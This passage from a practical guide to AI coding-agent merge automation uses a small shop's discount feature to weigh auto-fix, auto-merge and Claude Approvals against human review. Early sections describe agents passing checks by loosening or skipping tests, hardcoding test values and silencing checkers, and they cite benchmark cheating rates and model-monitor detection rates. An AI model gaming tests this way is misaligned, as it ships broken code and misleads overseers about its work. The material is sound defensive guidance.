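
| Sign | Example at the shop | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test expects something looser or different | "Less than 40" replaces "36" | The owner changed the rule |
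| A test disappears, or the code skips it | `test.skip` in front of the reload test | The feature no longer exists |
| The code mentions a value from a test | `basket.id === "test-reload"` | None that is likely |
| The code silences a checker | `// @ts-ignore` | The checker is wrong about this line |
| The code catches an error and does nothing | An empty `catch` around the price calculation | The error really is harmless |
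| The repair changes how the tests run | A new test command in `package.json` | The team is replacing its test tool |

Comparing the number of tests in the CI output before and after the repair is a quick extra check. If 214 tests ran before and 213 afterwards, one is missing. The count also falls if a program reports success by stopping before it reaches the failing test.

Asking a second model to read the diff catches only some cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had models look for cheating in the attempts they had collected, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on short, self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% in real software projects. The longer diffs in those projects made cheating easier to hide and to justify plausibly.

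### Making cheating harder

Hiding the tests from the agent was the most effective measure in *ImpossibleBench* and brought cheating close to zero. A team can do this by keeping a few important tests in a separate repository and having CI report only whether they passed. But when one fails, Claude has little information to work from, so hidden tests suit a final check better than everyday repairs.

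Anthropic recommends blocking edits to the test files, which prevents the first cheat in the reload example but not the second. Property tests help with the second, because it is easy to write a special case for one basket but hard to do so for thousands of generated ones.

Giving the agent an honorable way out also works. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a person's help, GPT-5's cheating rate on another version of the software tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The shop's developer can put a similar instruction in `CLAUDE.md`:

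```markdown
When repairing a failed check, fix the cause in the code.
Don't change, skip or loosen a test, and don't silence a checker.
If you think the test is wrong, stop and explain why.
After two failed repairs, stop and list what you tried.
```

An instruction can fail, so the shop should also have GitHub enforce part of it. A file named `CODEOWNERS` lists who is responsible for which files. If branch protection requires approval from code owners, no change to those files can merge until one of them agrees. The shop could name the colleague who reviews its code:

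```text
/api/tests/      @shop-reviewer
/web/tests/      @shop-reviewer
/.github/        @shop-reviewer
package.json     @shop-reviewer
tsconfig.json    @shop-reviewer
```

The last three lines matter because an agent can also disable a test by changing the settings used to run it. `/ship` already doesn't commit changes in `.github`, which holds the shop's CI instructions, but Osmani doesn't list `package.json` or `tsconfig.json`, which hold the test command and the type checker's settings. The code owner has to be someone other than the developer who opens the pull request, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own.

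## Letting a pull request merge without a person

The desktop app's auto-merge switch, "Merge when ready", is next to auto-fix and applies to one pull request at a time. If it is on for the discount pull request, the branch merges into main once GitHub's conditions are met, without anyone clicking a button.

### What the switch needs and whose rights it uses

An administrator first has to allow auto-merge in the repository's GitHub settings. A private repository also needs a paid GitHub plan.

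The app uses the GitHub CLI on the developer's machine, so the merge happens under the developer's account and Claude has no merge rights of its own. According to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*, anyone with write permission can set a pull request to merge automatically. If someone without that permission then pushes to it, GitHub turns auto-merge off, so their changes don't merge automatically.

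Giving a developer too many rights is a bigger problem than giving too few. If the shop's developer can bypass GitHub's branch rules as an administrator, so can a command that Claude runs under the same login. Anthropic advises teams to turn bypassing off.

Claude Code uses a squash merge, which makes the discount field easy to revert. The pull request's page still shows the separate repairs.

### Which checks GitHub waits for

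The desktop switch now turns on GitHub's own auto-merge, which waits until all *required* reviews and all *required* checks have passed. Anthropic writes in the desktop manual that Claude merges "once all checks pass", but GitHub's narrower rule should apply.

A check that isn't required still runs and its result appears on the pull request, but GitHub merges even if the check fails or hasn't finished. An administrator therefore has to mark every check that should block a merge as required in the branch protection rule, as zonca.dev's *Auto-merge GitHub Pull Requests After GitHub Actions Pass* (2025) explains. This step is easy to forget when adding a new check to CI.

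### The discount pull request under three sets of rules

Suppose the type error from the build check is still unfixed, so the checkout page breaks when a customer enters an expired code. The developer pushes at 10:00 and tries to turn on auto-merge. The style check passes at 10:02, the tests pass at 10:12, and the build fails at 10:15. The colleague approves the pull request at 14:30.

| Branch protection | What GitHub waits for | What happens |
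|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Anyone with write access can merge from 10:00, and GitHub doesn't offer auto-merge |
| The tests must pass | The tests | GitHub merges at 10:12, three minutes before the build fails |
| The tests must pass and one person must approve | The tests and the colleague | GitHub merges at 14:30, although the build has been red for four hours |

In the unprotected repository, GitHub has nothing to wait for, and it shows the auto-merge option only on pull requests that can't merge immediately. The desktop switch is unreliable there because it may do nothing, or the branch may merge before the tests finish. Adding one required check is enough to avoid this.

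In the second repository, the bug is merged while the developer is working on something else. Customers then get the broken page, unless the shop's release process stops on the same type error. The administrator's mistake was to require only one of the three checks; the tests worked as intended.

In the third repository, the colleague can see the failing build before approving and may ask about it. But GitHub counts the approval whether or not the colleague looked at the build. If the colleague had approved at 10:05, the pull request would have merged at 10:12, as in the second repository.

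Requiring all three checks solves the problem in both protected repositories. The pull request then waits until a person or auto-fix repairs the build. If auto-fix and auto-merge are both on and no approval is required, a repair that weakens a test can merge into main without anyone reviewing it.

### When two good changes break main together

Passing checks apply to the code that CI tested, and main may have changed since then. Suppose the discount pull request changes `getTotal()` to return both the total and the discount instead of a single number. Meanwhile, the colleague opens a pull request for gift wrapping, which adds €3 to the result of `getTotal()`. That pull request starts from the old main, where `getTotal()` still returns a number.

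Both pull requests pass all their checks. They edit different files, so Git finds no merge conflict. After both have merged, the server adds 3 to an object containing two values, so a customer who orders gift wrapping sees `[object Object]3` instead of a price.

GitHub's setting "Require branches to be up to date before merging", which zonca.dev recommends, prevents this. After the discount field merges, the gift-wrapping branch is out of date, so the colleague has to bring in the new main. The tests then run again and fail if any of them covers the price of gift wrapping.

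Keeping branches up to date takes more CI runs as a team grows, because each merge makes all the other branches out of date. If five pull requests are ready and the remaining ones update after each merge, CI runs 15 times (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). PR Steward can update the branches, but it can't reduce the number of runs.

A merge queue puts the pull requests in order instead. Before each merge, it reruns the checks on the latest main with the change applied, as Wang describes in the Claude Code team's account of its own process. If the discount field is first, the queue tests gift wrapping together with it and keeps gift wrapping out of main if the tests fail. The developers don't have to update anything by hand.

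Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, received more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, or about 21 a minute. No one could keep a branch up to date by hand at that rate. The up-to-date setting is enough for a team that merges twice a day. Neither method finds a clash that no test covers.

### Claude Approvals

Branch protection requires the same number of approvals whether a pull request corrects a spelling mistake or rewrites the price calculation. `CODEOWNERS` can name different people for different files, but it can't take account of what the change does. Claude Approvals, still in beta, is meant to take that into account.

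A team writes its policy in `.claude/approvals.yml`. When someone opens a pull request, Approvals reads the version of that file on the default branch, finds every rule that matches the changed files, and applies the strictest. It then shows who still has to approve in a check with a title such as "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, changes to billing code need approval from two people, and changes to test data need approval from one person once Code Review passes.

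Each rule lists paths and a verdict, which sets whether Claude may approve changes to them and how many "seats", meaning people, a change needs. A rule can also have a condition. Some conditions use facts about the pull request, such as its length or who opened it. Others use a classifier, a plain-language question that a model answers for each change, such as "Could this change what a customer pays?" Conditions can't use CI results, so the tests still have to be required checks in GitHub.

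Claude approves a pull request only if one rule allows it and all the other matching rules agree. It doesn't approve changes to files that no rule covers. Whatever the policy, it can't approve changes to certain files, including the policy files themselves and `CODEOWNERS`.

Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a developer who loosens a rule can't benefit from it until that change has merged. A team should name a code owner for the `.claude` folder to review such changes. Once an organization meets the prerequisites, any developer with merge rights can activate Approvals by merging such a file into that branch. The Claude organization's owners can disable it everywhere.

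### When its verdict blocks or permits a merge

The verdict's effect depends on the policy's mode and on GitHub's settings. In observe mode, the check shows what the policy would have decided, but Claude doesn't approve anything. In enforce mode, Claude can post an approving review when the policy allows it.

| Situation | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|
| Observe mode, check not required | None |
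| Observe mode, check required | Normally none, because the check ends as neutral and GitHub treats that as a pass |
| Enforce mode, check not required | The check can't block, but Claude's approving review can count toward GitHub's required approvals |
| Enforce mode, check required | The merge waits until the policy is satisfied |
| GitHub also requires a code owner, and all the owners are people | Claude's approval isn't enough |

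The third row is the most likely to surprise a team. If the shop's branch rule requires one approval, Claude's review can count as that approval, although whoever wrote the rule probably meant approval by a colleague.

By default, a pull request's author fills one seat without having to approve anything, so a rule with `seats: 1` lets a developer's own pull request through without a second reader. With `seats: 0`, a pull request opened by a bot can merge without any person having looked at it.

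Claude can approve a pull request without reviewing the code, because a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't itself start a Code Review. Anthropic recommends requiring a passed review before Claude approves. Without that requirement, auto-merge can put code into main that neither a person nor a model has examined.

Observe mode is the recommended way to start, but it has side effects. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, warns that adding a policy file can stop automatic Code Reviews. If the policy covers every file in a pull request, the review normally won't start unless a matching rule names `claude/code_review`. Observe mode can also cost money, because any classifiers and reviews it uses consume paid tokens.

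Approvals is available on the Team and Enterprise plans. Organizations can't use it if they use Zero Data Retention, their own encryption keys or Anthropic's configuration for health data.

### A policy for the shop

In words, the shop's policy could be:

- Claude may approve changes to the `docs` folder if Code Review passes.
- Changes to the server or the checkout page need a person other than the author.
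- Changes to tests, CI settings or Claude's instructions need a person other than the author.
- Any other change needs a person too, if a classifier decides that it could affect what a customer pays.

The second rule might look like this in the file:

```yaml
version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Payment code needs a person other than the author."
    paths: ["api/**", "web/checkout.js"]
    verdict:
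      claude: comments
      seats: [{ count: 1, from: [humans, "!pr/authors"] }]
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

Here `claude: comments` means that Claude doesn't approve, `!pr/authors` excludes the author, and the last line keeps the automatic reviews running.

The discount pull request changes `api/discount.js`, so it waits for the colleague. It still waits if the developer also explains the new field in `docs`, because the strictest rule applies to the whole pull request.

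The documentation rule specifies a folder because a rule for all Markdown files would also match `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md` and conflict with the rule that protects Claude's instructions.

The classifier in the last rule can only add a requirement for human review, so a wrong answer leaves the team no worse off than with the path rules alone. Letting it waive review would be riskier, because its answer would have to be right every time and would be based on text that the pull request's author controls.

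### Copilot's approvals

Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship: Claude darf PRs freigeben*, writes that Anthropic is catching up with GitHub, whose AI assistant, Copilot, gained the ability to approve pull requests in September. A year earlier, Copilot's reviews were only comments and didn't count toward required approvals.

With either product, a rule requiring one approval may no longer guarantee that a person reads the pull request. If GitHub requires a code owner's approval and every code owner is a person, then a person must approve, whichever company's model has also done so. A team that uses both products should check this setting before it compares their policies.

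### The case for merging without a human reader

The main argument for merging without a person is that people can't review changes fast enough. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its engineers' code output had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, calls the pull request queue "the new constraint" for teams that use coding agents. At five minutes each, reading the 30,000 daily changes in Anthropic's repository would take 2,500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 300 people.

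Few teams have more pull requests than they can review. If a team opens ten a week, one person can read them all in an afternoon. A team that can't keep up could also merge fewer changes.

The second argument is that much of the human review that automatic merging would remove is worth little. Anthropic's customers say reviewers only skim many of their pull requests, which resembles the "approval fatigue" Anthropic describes for permission prompts. Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

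That is a good argument against requiring the same approval for every change, but a weaker one for removing people from the changes that matter, because even a quick look can catch something a model has no way of knowing. The colleague may remember that the owner wanted one discount per order, even if nobody wrote it down. If people read fewer routine changes, they may read the others more carefully, but a team would have to make sure they do.

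The third argument is that mistakes do little harm if a team can undo them quickly. The Claude Code team puts changes behind flags, which are switches that turn a feature off without a new release. The team releases a change to Anthropic's employees first, then gradually to the public. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can revert the change.

At the shop, whatever reaches main goes straight to customers. Fast rollback depends on noticing the problem, and the shop's double discount is easy to miss. A customer who clicks twice pays €32.40 instead of €36 and has no reason to complain, so the owner may find out only when doing the accounts. Reverting the merge then prevents further losses, but it doesn't recover the €3.60 lost on each of those orders, and a revert can't undo a leak of customer data. The owner could copy Anthropic's approval rules in an afternoon,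 but would not be copying the other safeguards that make those rules reasonable.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that the agents miss things. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". At launch, KBY Technologies had seen no independent assessment of how well the product approves code (*Anthropic's Claude Ship Can Now Approve Pull Requests*, 2026).

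Supporters can reply that people miss bugs too, which is true, and that a model's reviews don't get worse between the first diff and the thousandth. The important question is whether more bugs get through when only tests and models check the code. The Claude Code team therefore tracks its reverts and incidents. It aims for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as neither reverts nor incidents increase. But reverts only reflect mistakes that somebody found. And if Claude wrote, reviewed and approved a change, it is likely to have missed some of the same errors in review that it missed when writing.

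Separation of duties is the principle that no one person should be able to both make a change and put it into operation. It protects against fraud as well as mistakes. A developer who wanted to send some of the shop's payments to a different account would need a colleague to approve the change.

Anthropic accepts that this protection holds only if GitHub requires a person's approval, and that requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough because a bot's review can count toward it. It advises making people the code owners of every path, canceling approvals when new commits arrive, and keeping the code owners' logins away from agents. Otherwise, if the colleague also runs Claude Code with a signed-in GitHub CLI, an agent on that machine could in principle approve a pull request in the colleague's name. This advice is incompatible with letting Claude alone approve changes, so a company that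 needs strict separation of duties can use Approvals to ask for more people but not fewer.

Audit rules can determine whether a company may let pull requests merge without a person. If a company relies on manual code reviews, version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments, requires someone other than the author to do them. The standard also allows automated methods, so it doesn't rule out AI review, but the company should ask its assessor before changing an approval process it has already described to them. Automation may even improve record-keeping, because the pull request stores the findings, repairs and approvals in one place, whereas a colleague's approval without comments leaves only a name and a time.

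The last objection is that when Claude approves a faulty change, a person who may never have seen the code is still accountable to the customers. The Claude Code team's answer is "You land it, you own it", which makes the author responsible. That is fair if the author knows what the change does and is around when it merges, but much less fair if they turned on auto-merge at six in the evening and the change went live at nine. KBY Technologies recommends recording who approved the policy, which puts some of the responsibility on the person who decided that such changes could merge without anyone reading them.

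KBY Technologies also cites an engineer who told The Register that Claude may only read from Git at their company, so that developers keep the overview and decide what to commit. That rule excludes nearly everything in the desktop update, including auto-fix. But it protects what Wang lists as the second job of code review, teaching the team how its own program works. A team of two developers loses half of that knowledge when one leaves, and more if the other has never read the code.

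The case for merging changes that nobody has read is convincing when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to spot and reverse, and weak otherwise. Even in its published example, Anthropic was cautious. Some documentation had confused a customer. A product manager asked another Anthropic agent, Claude Tag, whether anyone was working on the problem, and the agent opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no blocking problems and the change passed Claude Approvals, but Pogorelec reports that a documentation reviewer had also signed off.

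### Deciding which changes qualify

Osmani treats the final merge decision as one that a team makes in advance, in its branch protection and policy file. The team can decide for one kind of change at a time by asking these questions in order. If the answer to any of the first three is "yes", a person should read every change of that kind.

1. **Could a mistake affect money, personal data or who has access to what?** The discount field stops here.
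2. **Does the change affect the safeguards themselves?** These include tests, CI settings, `CODEOWNERS`, the approval policy and Claude's instructions.
3. **Does a contract, an auditor or the law require a second person?**
4. **Would a required check fail if the change were wrong?** If no test covers it, a green result is poor evidence.
5. **Would someone notice a mistake within a day?** A broken page is easy to notice, and a discount that is too generous isn't.
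6. **Would a revert undo all the damage?** It wouldn't bring back deleted orders.

If the answer to any of the last three questions is "no", the change should also go to a person. Documentation can be an exception to question 4, because few tests cover it and most mistakes in it do little harm.

| Change at the shop | Decision |
|---|---|
| A spelling correction in `docs` | May merge unread |
| A new color for the "Apply" button | May merge unread, if a test checks that the button still works |
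| A newer version of an outside code library | A person |
| A looser test for discount codes | A person |
| The discount field | A person |

Cornelißen thinks Claude's approval may be suitable for updates to outside libraries, while KBY Technologies includes them among the changes that always need a person. KBY's advice is better for this shop because an update brings in code that nobody at the shop wrote, and that code can run on the same server as the payments.

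Once the list is ready, the shop can introduce it in stages:

1. Make all three existing checks required, and require branches to be up to date.
2. Write the policy, start it in observe mode and confirm that Code Review still runs.
3. For each change that Claude would have approved, have a person read it anyway and record whether they would have objected.
4. If the results are good, switch to enforce mode for one folder and make the Claude Approvals check required.
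5. Read a few of the unread merges every month, and put a person back on any kind of change that causes trouble.

The third step gives weaker evidence than it seems to. If a person reads 60 changes that Claude would have approved and objects to none, the true share of bad approvals could still be as high as about 5%, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes. At ten such changes a month, the shop needs six months to reach 60. A small team should therefore decide which changes can go unread mainly by how much harm a mistake could do, and use the trial to find errors in the policy file.

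## Measuring whether the automation helps

A trial of the approval policy can show whether particular merges were safe, but not whether the features save anyone time. To measure that, the shop needs figures from before it turned the features on. The developer can reconstruct some of them later, because GitHub keeps the dates of every pull request. But GitHub doesn't record how many minutes the colleague spent reading diffs, so the two of them should start noting that down a month or so before turning the features on.

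### What to record

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | Merges per week | Three small pull requests count for more than one large one |
| Share reverted | Merges reverted within 14 days, divided by all merges | A fault that someone fixes or switches off isn't a revert |
| Incidents | Faults that reached customers, dated by the merge that caused them | They are rare, and silent faults don't appear |
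| Waiting time | Hours from opening to merging, split by what the pull request was waiting for | One stage can shrink while the total hardly changes |
| Human time | Minutes spent reviewing, plus minutes spent on faults after the merge | Approvals can fall only because the rules changed |
| Cost | Subscriptions, usage and paid reviews, per merged pull request | It falls if the same work goes into more pull requests |

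The first two measures can both improve even if the work does not. Suppose Claude splits the discount field into three pull requests, one each for the server rule, the page and the tests. If the developer later reverts the server rule, that counts as one revert in three merges, whereas with a single pull request it would have been one in one. Small pull requests are good practice, so this can happen without anyone trying to make the figures look better. Counting the owner's finished requests as well is a simple way to notice it.

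Auto-fix should help most with waiting time, but only with the part when a failed check sits unnoticed. A pull request might take 26 hours to merge because the checks run for one hour, a failed check sits unnoticed for five, and a colleague takes 20 to get to the review. If auto-fix removed the five hours entirely, the total would fall by 19%. Reviewers often account for much of the delay. At Cloudflare, the median wait for a first review was often several hours before the company built its AI reviewer.

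The measure of human time has to include repairing faults as well as reviewing code. Wang adds the two together, because faster reviews are worthless if they only lead to more repairs. The automation's cost also has to be compared with the value of the time it saves. If it adds $25 to a pull request and an hour of the developer's time costs $75, it has to save 20 minutes to pay for itself.

For a small team, the share of merges reverted is almost useless as a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3% at the usual significance level, a team needs about 1,500 merges before the change and another 1,500 after it. At 40 merges a month, each period would take more than three years. Every pull request has a waiting time, so an effect on waiting should show up much sooner.

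Comparing pull requests that got the automation with those that didn't is often misleading. Scott's newsletter reports that at the software company Intercom, pull requests approved by AI ship five times faster and are reverted less often. But a risk score determines who reviews each one. If the AI gets the safer changes, its pull requests would ship faster and be reverted less often even if its reviews caught no problems.

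The shop can avoid this problem because auto-fix is set separately for each pull request. The developer tosses a coin when opening one and turns auto-fix on for heads. After a few months, they compare the two groups on waiting time and minutes of work. A pull request should stay in its original group even if the developer later changes the setting, since otherwise the difficult ones would end up in whichever group the developer prefers for them. Auto-verify applies to a whole project, so the shop would have to turn it on and off in alternate weeks.

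### How the Claude Code team checks its own code

The most detailed public case is Anthropic's own. On the Claude Code team, writing code rarely slows anyone down now, and verification, review and security have become the bottlenecks, according to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Wang and two colleagues described the checks in October 2026:

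| Stage | What happens | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the first one's conversation | None directly |
| Required CI | Style, type and test checks on several operating systems, plus build and packaging | A failure blocks it |
| Code review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding | An open finding blocks it |
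| Security review | A separate pass | An open finding blocks it |
| Approval by risk | A classifier asks for no person, one or two | It waits for them |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest main | A failure blocks it |
| After the merge | Employees get the change first, then the public in stages | The team can switch it off, repair it or revert it |

This is stricter than what a customer gets by default, since Code Review's own check can't block a merge.

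Claude reviews and repairs most changes at least once before a person sees them. Changes to some paths always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and the CI files among these paths, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The level of approval depends on the change, regardless of who wrote it. claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, questions this rule because a small change can affect fragile old code, and an author who knows that code is less likely to break it. This concern is reasonable for any classifier that judges mainly by the diff.

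The team wants most pull requests to need at most one person, without more reverts or incidents. To measure this, it tracks human comments, the time a pull request spends waiting for people, and the number of human approvals, both the median and the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is useful because the median could be one approval even if some pull requests each needed five.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which exposed a gap in this kind of measurement. When agents do both the repair and the review, each repair gives the reviewer new code to examine, and fatigue doesn't end the cycle. The article also reports a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. In such a case, each round can find a real problem without bringing the change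 closer to being finished.

A run like that takes no human time, so most of the team's measures would look fine the next morning, but the cost would be high. At the public price of $15 to $25 a review, 50 reviews of one pull request would cost $750 to $1,250. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. paddo has no such limit, and had a pull request in which each round found more refund bugs, some possibly introduced by the previous round's repairs.

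The team also says there is a control it doesn't yet have, according to InfoQ's summary of the post, which doesn't name it.

### More merges and a smaller share of reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Both are relative changes, so readers need a baseline to interpret them.

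Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 (5%), then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60 (3%). The revert rate fell by 40% even though the number of reverts rose by 20%.

The number of reverts is the number of merges times the share of merges that are reverted. Here, merges double and the share falls to 60% of its earlier level, so reverts rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). When merges more than double, the number of reverts can fall only if the share falls by more than half. Anthropic would probably have said "more than half" if the share had fallen that much, so the actual number of reverts most likely rose.

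Whether the increase from 50 faults to 60 is bad depends on how valuable the extra merges were. The share is the fairer measure of how carefully the team works, but the total still matters to the users who run into the faults and to whoever is on call to deal with them.

The share can also fall for reasons that have little to do with quality:

- **Smaller pull requests.** If the team now splits its work more finely, merges rise and the share falls, as with the discount field.
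- **Other remedies.** The team can turn a faulty feature off with a flag or repair it in a new pull request. Agents make such repairs cheap, so a fault that would have led to a revert in June might lead to a quick fix in September.
- **Less time to find faults.** A change merged on 28 September has had less time to go wrong than one merged on 3 June. A fixed window, such as 14 days after each merge, removes this difference.
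- **Fewer faults noticed.** In the invented example, suppose the team noticed 80% of its bad merges in June. Then 62.5 of the 1,000 were bad. At the same rate, 125 of September's 2,000 would be bad, and if the team noticed only 48% of those, it would again revert 60.

The last of these is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because it would be a large drop and the team watches incidents partly to catch it. A milder version is plausible on a team that deliberately has people read less code. Incidents would be the natural thing to check, but the two headline figures don't cover them.

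With those reservations, the figures are mildly encouraging, because the share should have risen if automatic review had been letting much more bad code through and people had been noticing it as reliably as before.

### What else changed that summer

The figures can't show what the desktop features contributed. Anthropic released the features in February and the comparison begins in June, so there is no baseline from before the release. The figures also don't separate the features' effect from that of the team's other practices. Osmani writes that an agent commonly handles the follow-up work on the team's open pull requests, which is close to what auto-fix does, but the same pull requests also go through the security review, the merge queue and the staged release.

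Claude itself improved in those months. For *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) had Claude add the public release dates of Anthropic's models to the company's chart of daily merges. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Willison guesses that the Fable and Mythos models are a key reason for the faster pace. A better model writes code that needs fewer reverts even if the review process stays the same.

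The product also changed. Anthropic had rewritten Bun, the program that runs Claude Code's JavaScript, in another programming language, and as far as Willison could tell, it began shipping Claude Code on the new version on 17 June. If this large change caused extra reverts in June, September would look better by comparison.

A count of merges can easily mislead, as Willison's chart of Anthropic's main repository shows. Merged changes there rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September (Anthropic, 2026). That is a twelvefold increase, while the count for Claude Code's repository only more than doubled over roughly the same months. During that time Anthropic also replaced pull requests in the main repository with "change requests" in a new review system, so the start and end of the chart don't count quite the same thing. In a "quiet week" at the end of July, merges fell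 below 1,000 a day, presumably because many employees were away. If so, the number of merges still depends heavily on people being there to ask for them.

### Pull requests by agents in other people's projects

Independent researchers have mostly studied open-source projects, where anyone can see what happened to a pull request. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a set of pull requests written by people. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% were merged without further changes.

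That is a good result for a tool that was a few months old, but the developers chose what to submit and may have corrected it first. The result therefore measures developers working with Claude, and is only weak evidence of what Claude would achieve alone. The pull requests date from early 2025, when Claude Code ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many newer models have been released since.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers a much larger collection, about 456,000 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code, and its results are less favorable. The agents worked fast, but maintainers accepted their pull requests less often than those by people, and the changes were structurally simpler. OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the pull requests, so the totals are a poor guide to Claude's performance.

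In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani and colleagues (2026) looked at about 33,000 pull requests by the same five agents. Maintainers were most likely to merge changes to documentation, CI and build files, and least likely to merge bug fixes and performance work. The rejected pull requests tended to be larger and often failed their checks. Auto-fix could help with the failed checks, but not when a maintainer doesn't want the change or never answers.

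All three studies measure success by whether code was merged. A team that uses auto-merge can't do this, because a merge may mean only that the checks passed.

### Patches that pass the tests

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR measured how much that difference matters. SWE-bench is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, and automated tests score each solution. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 solutions by AI models as if they were ordinary pull requests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

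METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human solutions they reviewed that the projects had already merged.

The models had only one attempt, whereas an author would normally revise the pull request in response to comments and try again. Newer models would probably do better too. Still, this is the best evidence that a change can pass its checks and not be good enough to merge. That is directly relevant to using auto-fix with auto-merge, which together merge a change once its checks pass.

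### Whether developers get more done

METR also ran the best-known experiment on speed. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

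That last result matters for any team that judges these features by how fast the work feels. The 19% figure is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools, returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new participants were 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, so the experiment left out the tasks where AI helps most.

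Studies of whole companies and projects avoid this problem by measuring the code produced. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default, while the share they reverted didn't change significantly. This resembles the Claude Code team's result, but Sarkar's study had a comparison group. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from comparing 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. The projects that adopted it produced more code at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and those increases lasted.

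Cursor users can choose between several companies' models, so neither study tests a particular one. The two results are compatible because more complex code doesn't cause reverts right away but may make every later change slower. A team that tracks its figures for only three months would miss this slowdown.

The closest evidence for current models is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the research group Epoch AI in November 2026. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

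Most of this was research rather than routine programming, and getting 82% of the way to a professional standard can still save a lot of work. But Epoch reports that the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people, and both habits would matter at the shop. A reviewer with that preference is poorly suited to telling the developer that Claude's discount rule is wrong.

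### Whether anyone needs to know the whole program

The measures so far don't cover the second job of code review, keeping the team's understanding of its program up to date. InfoQ gives two versions of the Claude Code team's view on this. It writes in the summary that nobody *keeps* a complete mental model of the code, but in the headline that nobody *needs* one.

The first version is hard to dispute. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison something similar in the summer: "no one knows every branching part of the codebase". This was true of large programs long before agents. The second version is a claim about what is safe, and claudenews disputes it. If Claude both writes the code and explains it on request, the team needs a way to catch explanations that are confident but wrong.

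Osmani (2026), a co-author of the post, had described this loss a few months earlier in *Agentic Code Review*. Osmani writes that teams used to learn how their systems fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs, which worked because reading code was faster than writing it. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes a similar argument in a July essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Before agents, anyone who wanted to change a colleague's storage system had to read the code and ask questions, which showed both of them whether they still agreed about how it worked. Ronacher accepts that much of this slowness was waste, but writes that "this friction synchronizes people".

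Practitioners disagree about whether developers should still read the code. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, no longer reads code and tells others to stop, except for truly critical systems. Agents produce the evidence that a change works, a second model checks it, and Bronsdon deals with the exceptions. Willison takes a middle position, arguing that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change, but that a developer needs some way to confirm that the agent did what they asked.

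A team at the software company Honeycomb considered reducing the amount of review but decided to "lean into the bottleneck" instead. The team still reviews the code, and also reviews the plan and the prompt that the AI worked from. This seems a sensible way to preserve understanding, because a plan is shorter than a diff and includes the intention that the code leaves out. For example, a colleague can read "A basket can have one discount" in a few seconds and learn something about the shop that they might not have learned from the diff.

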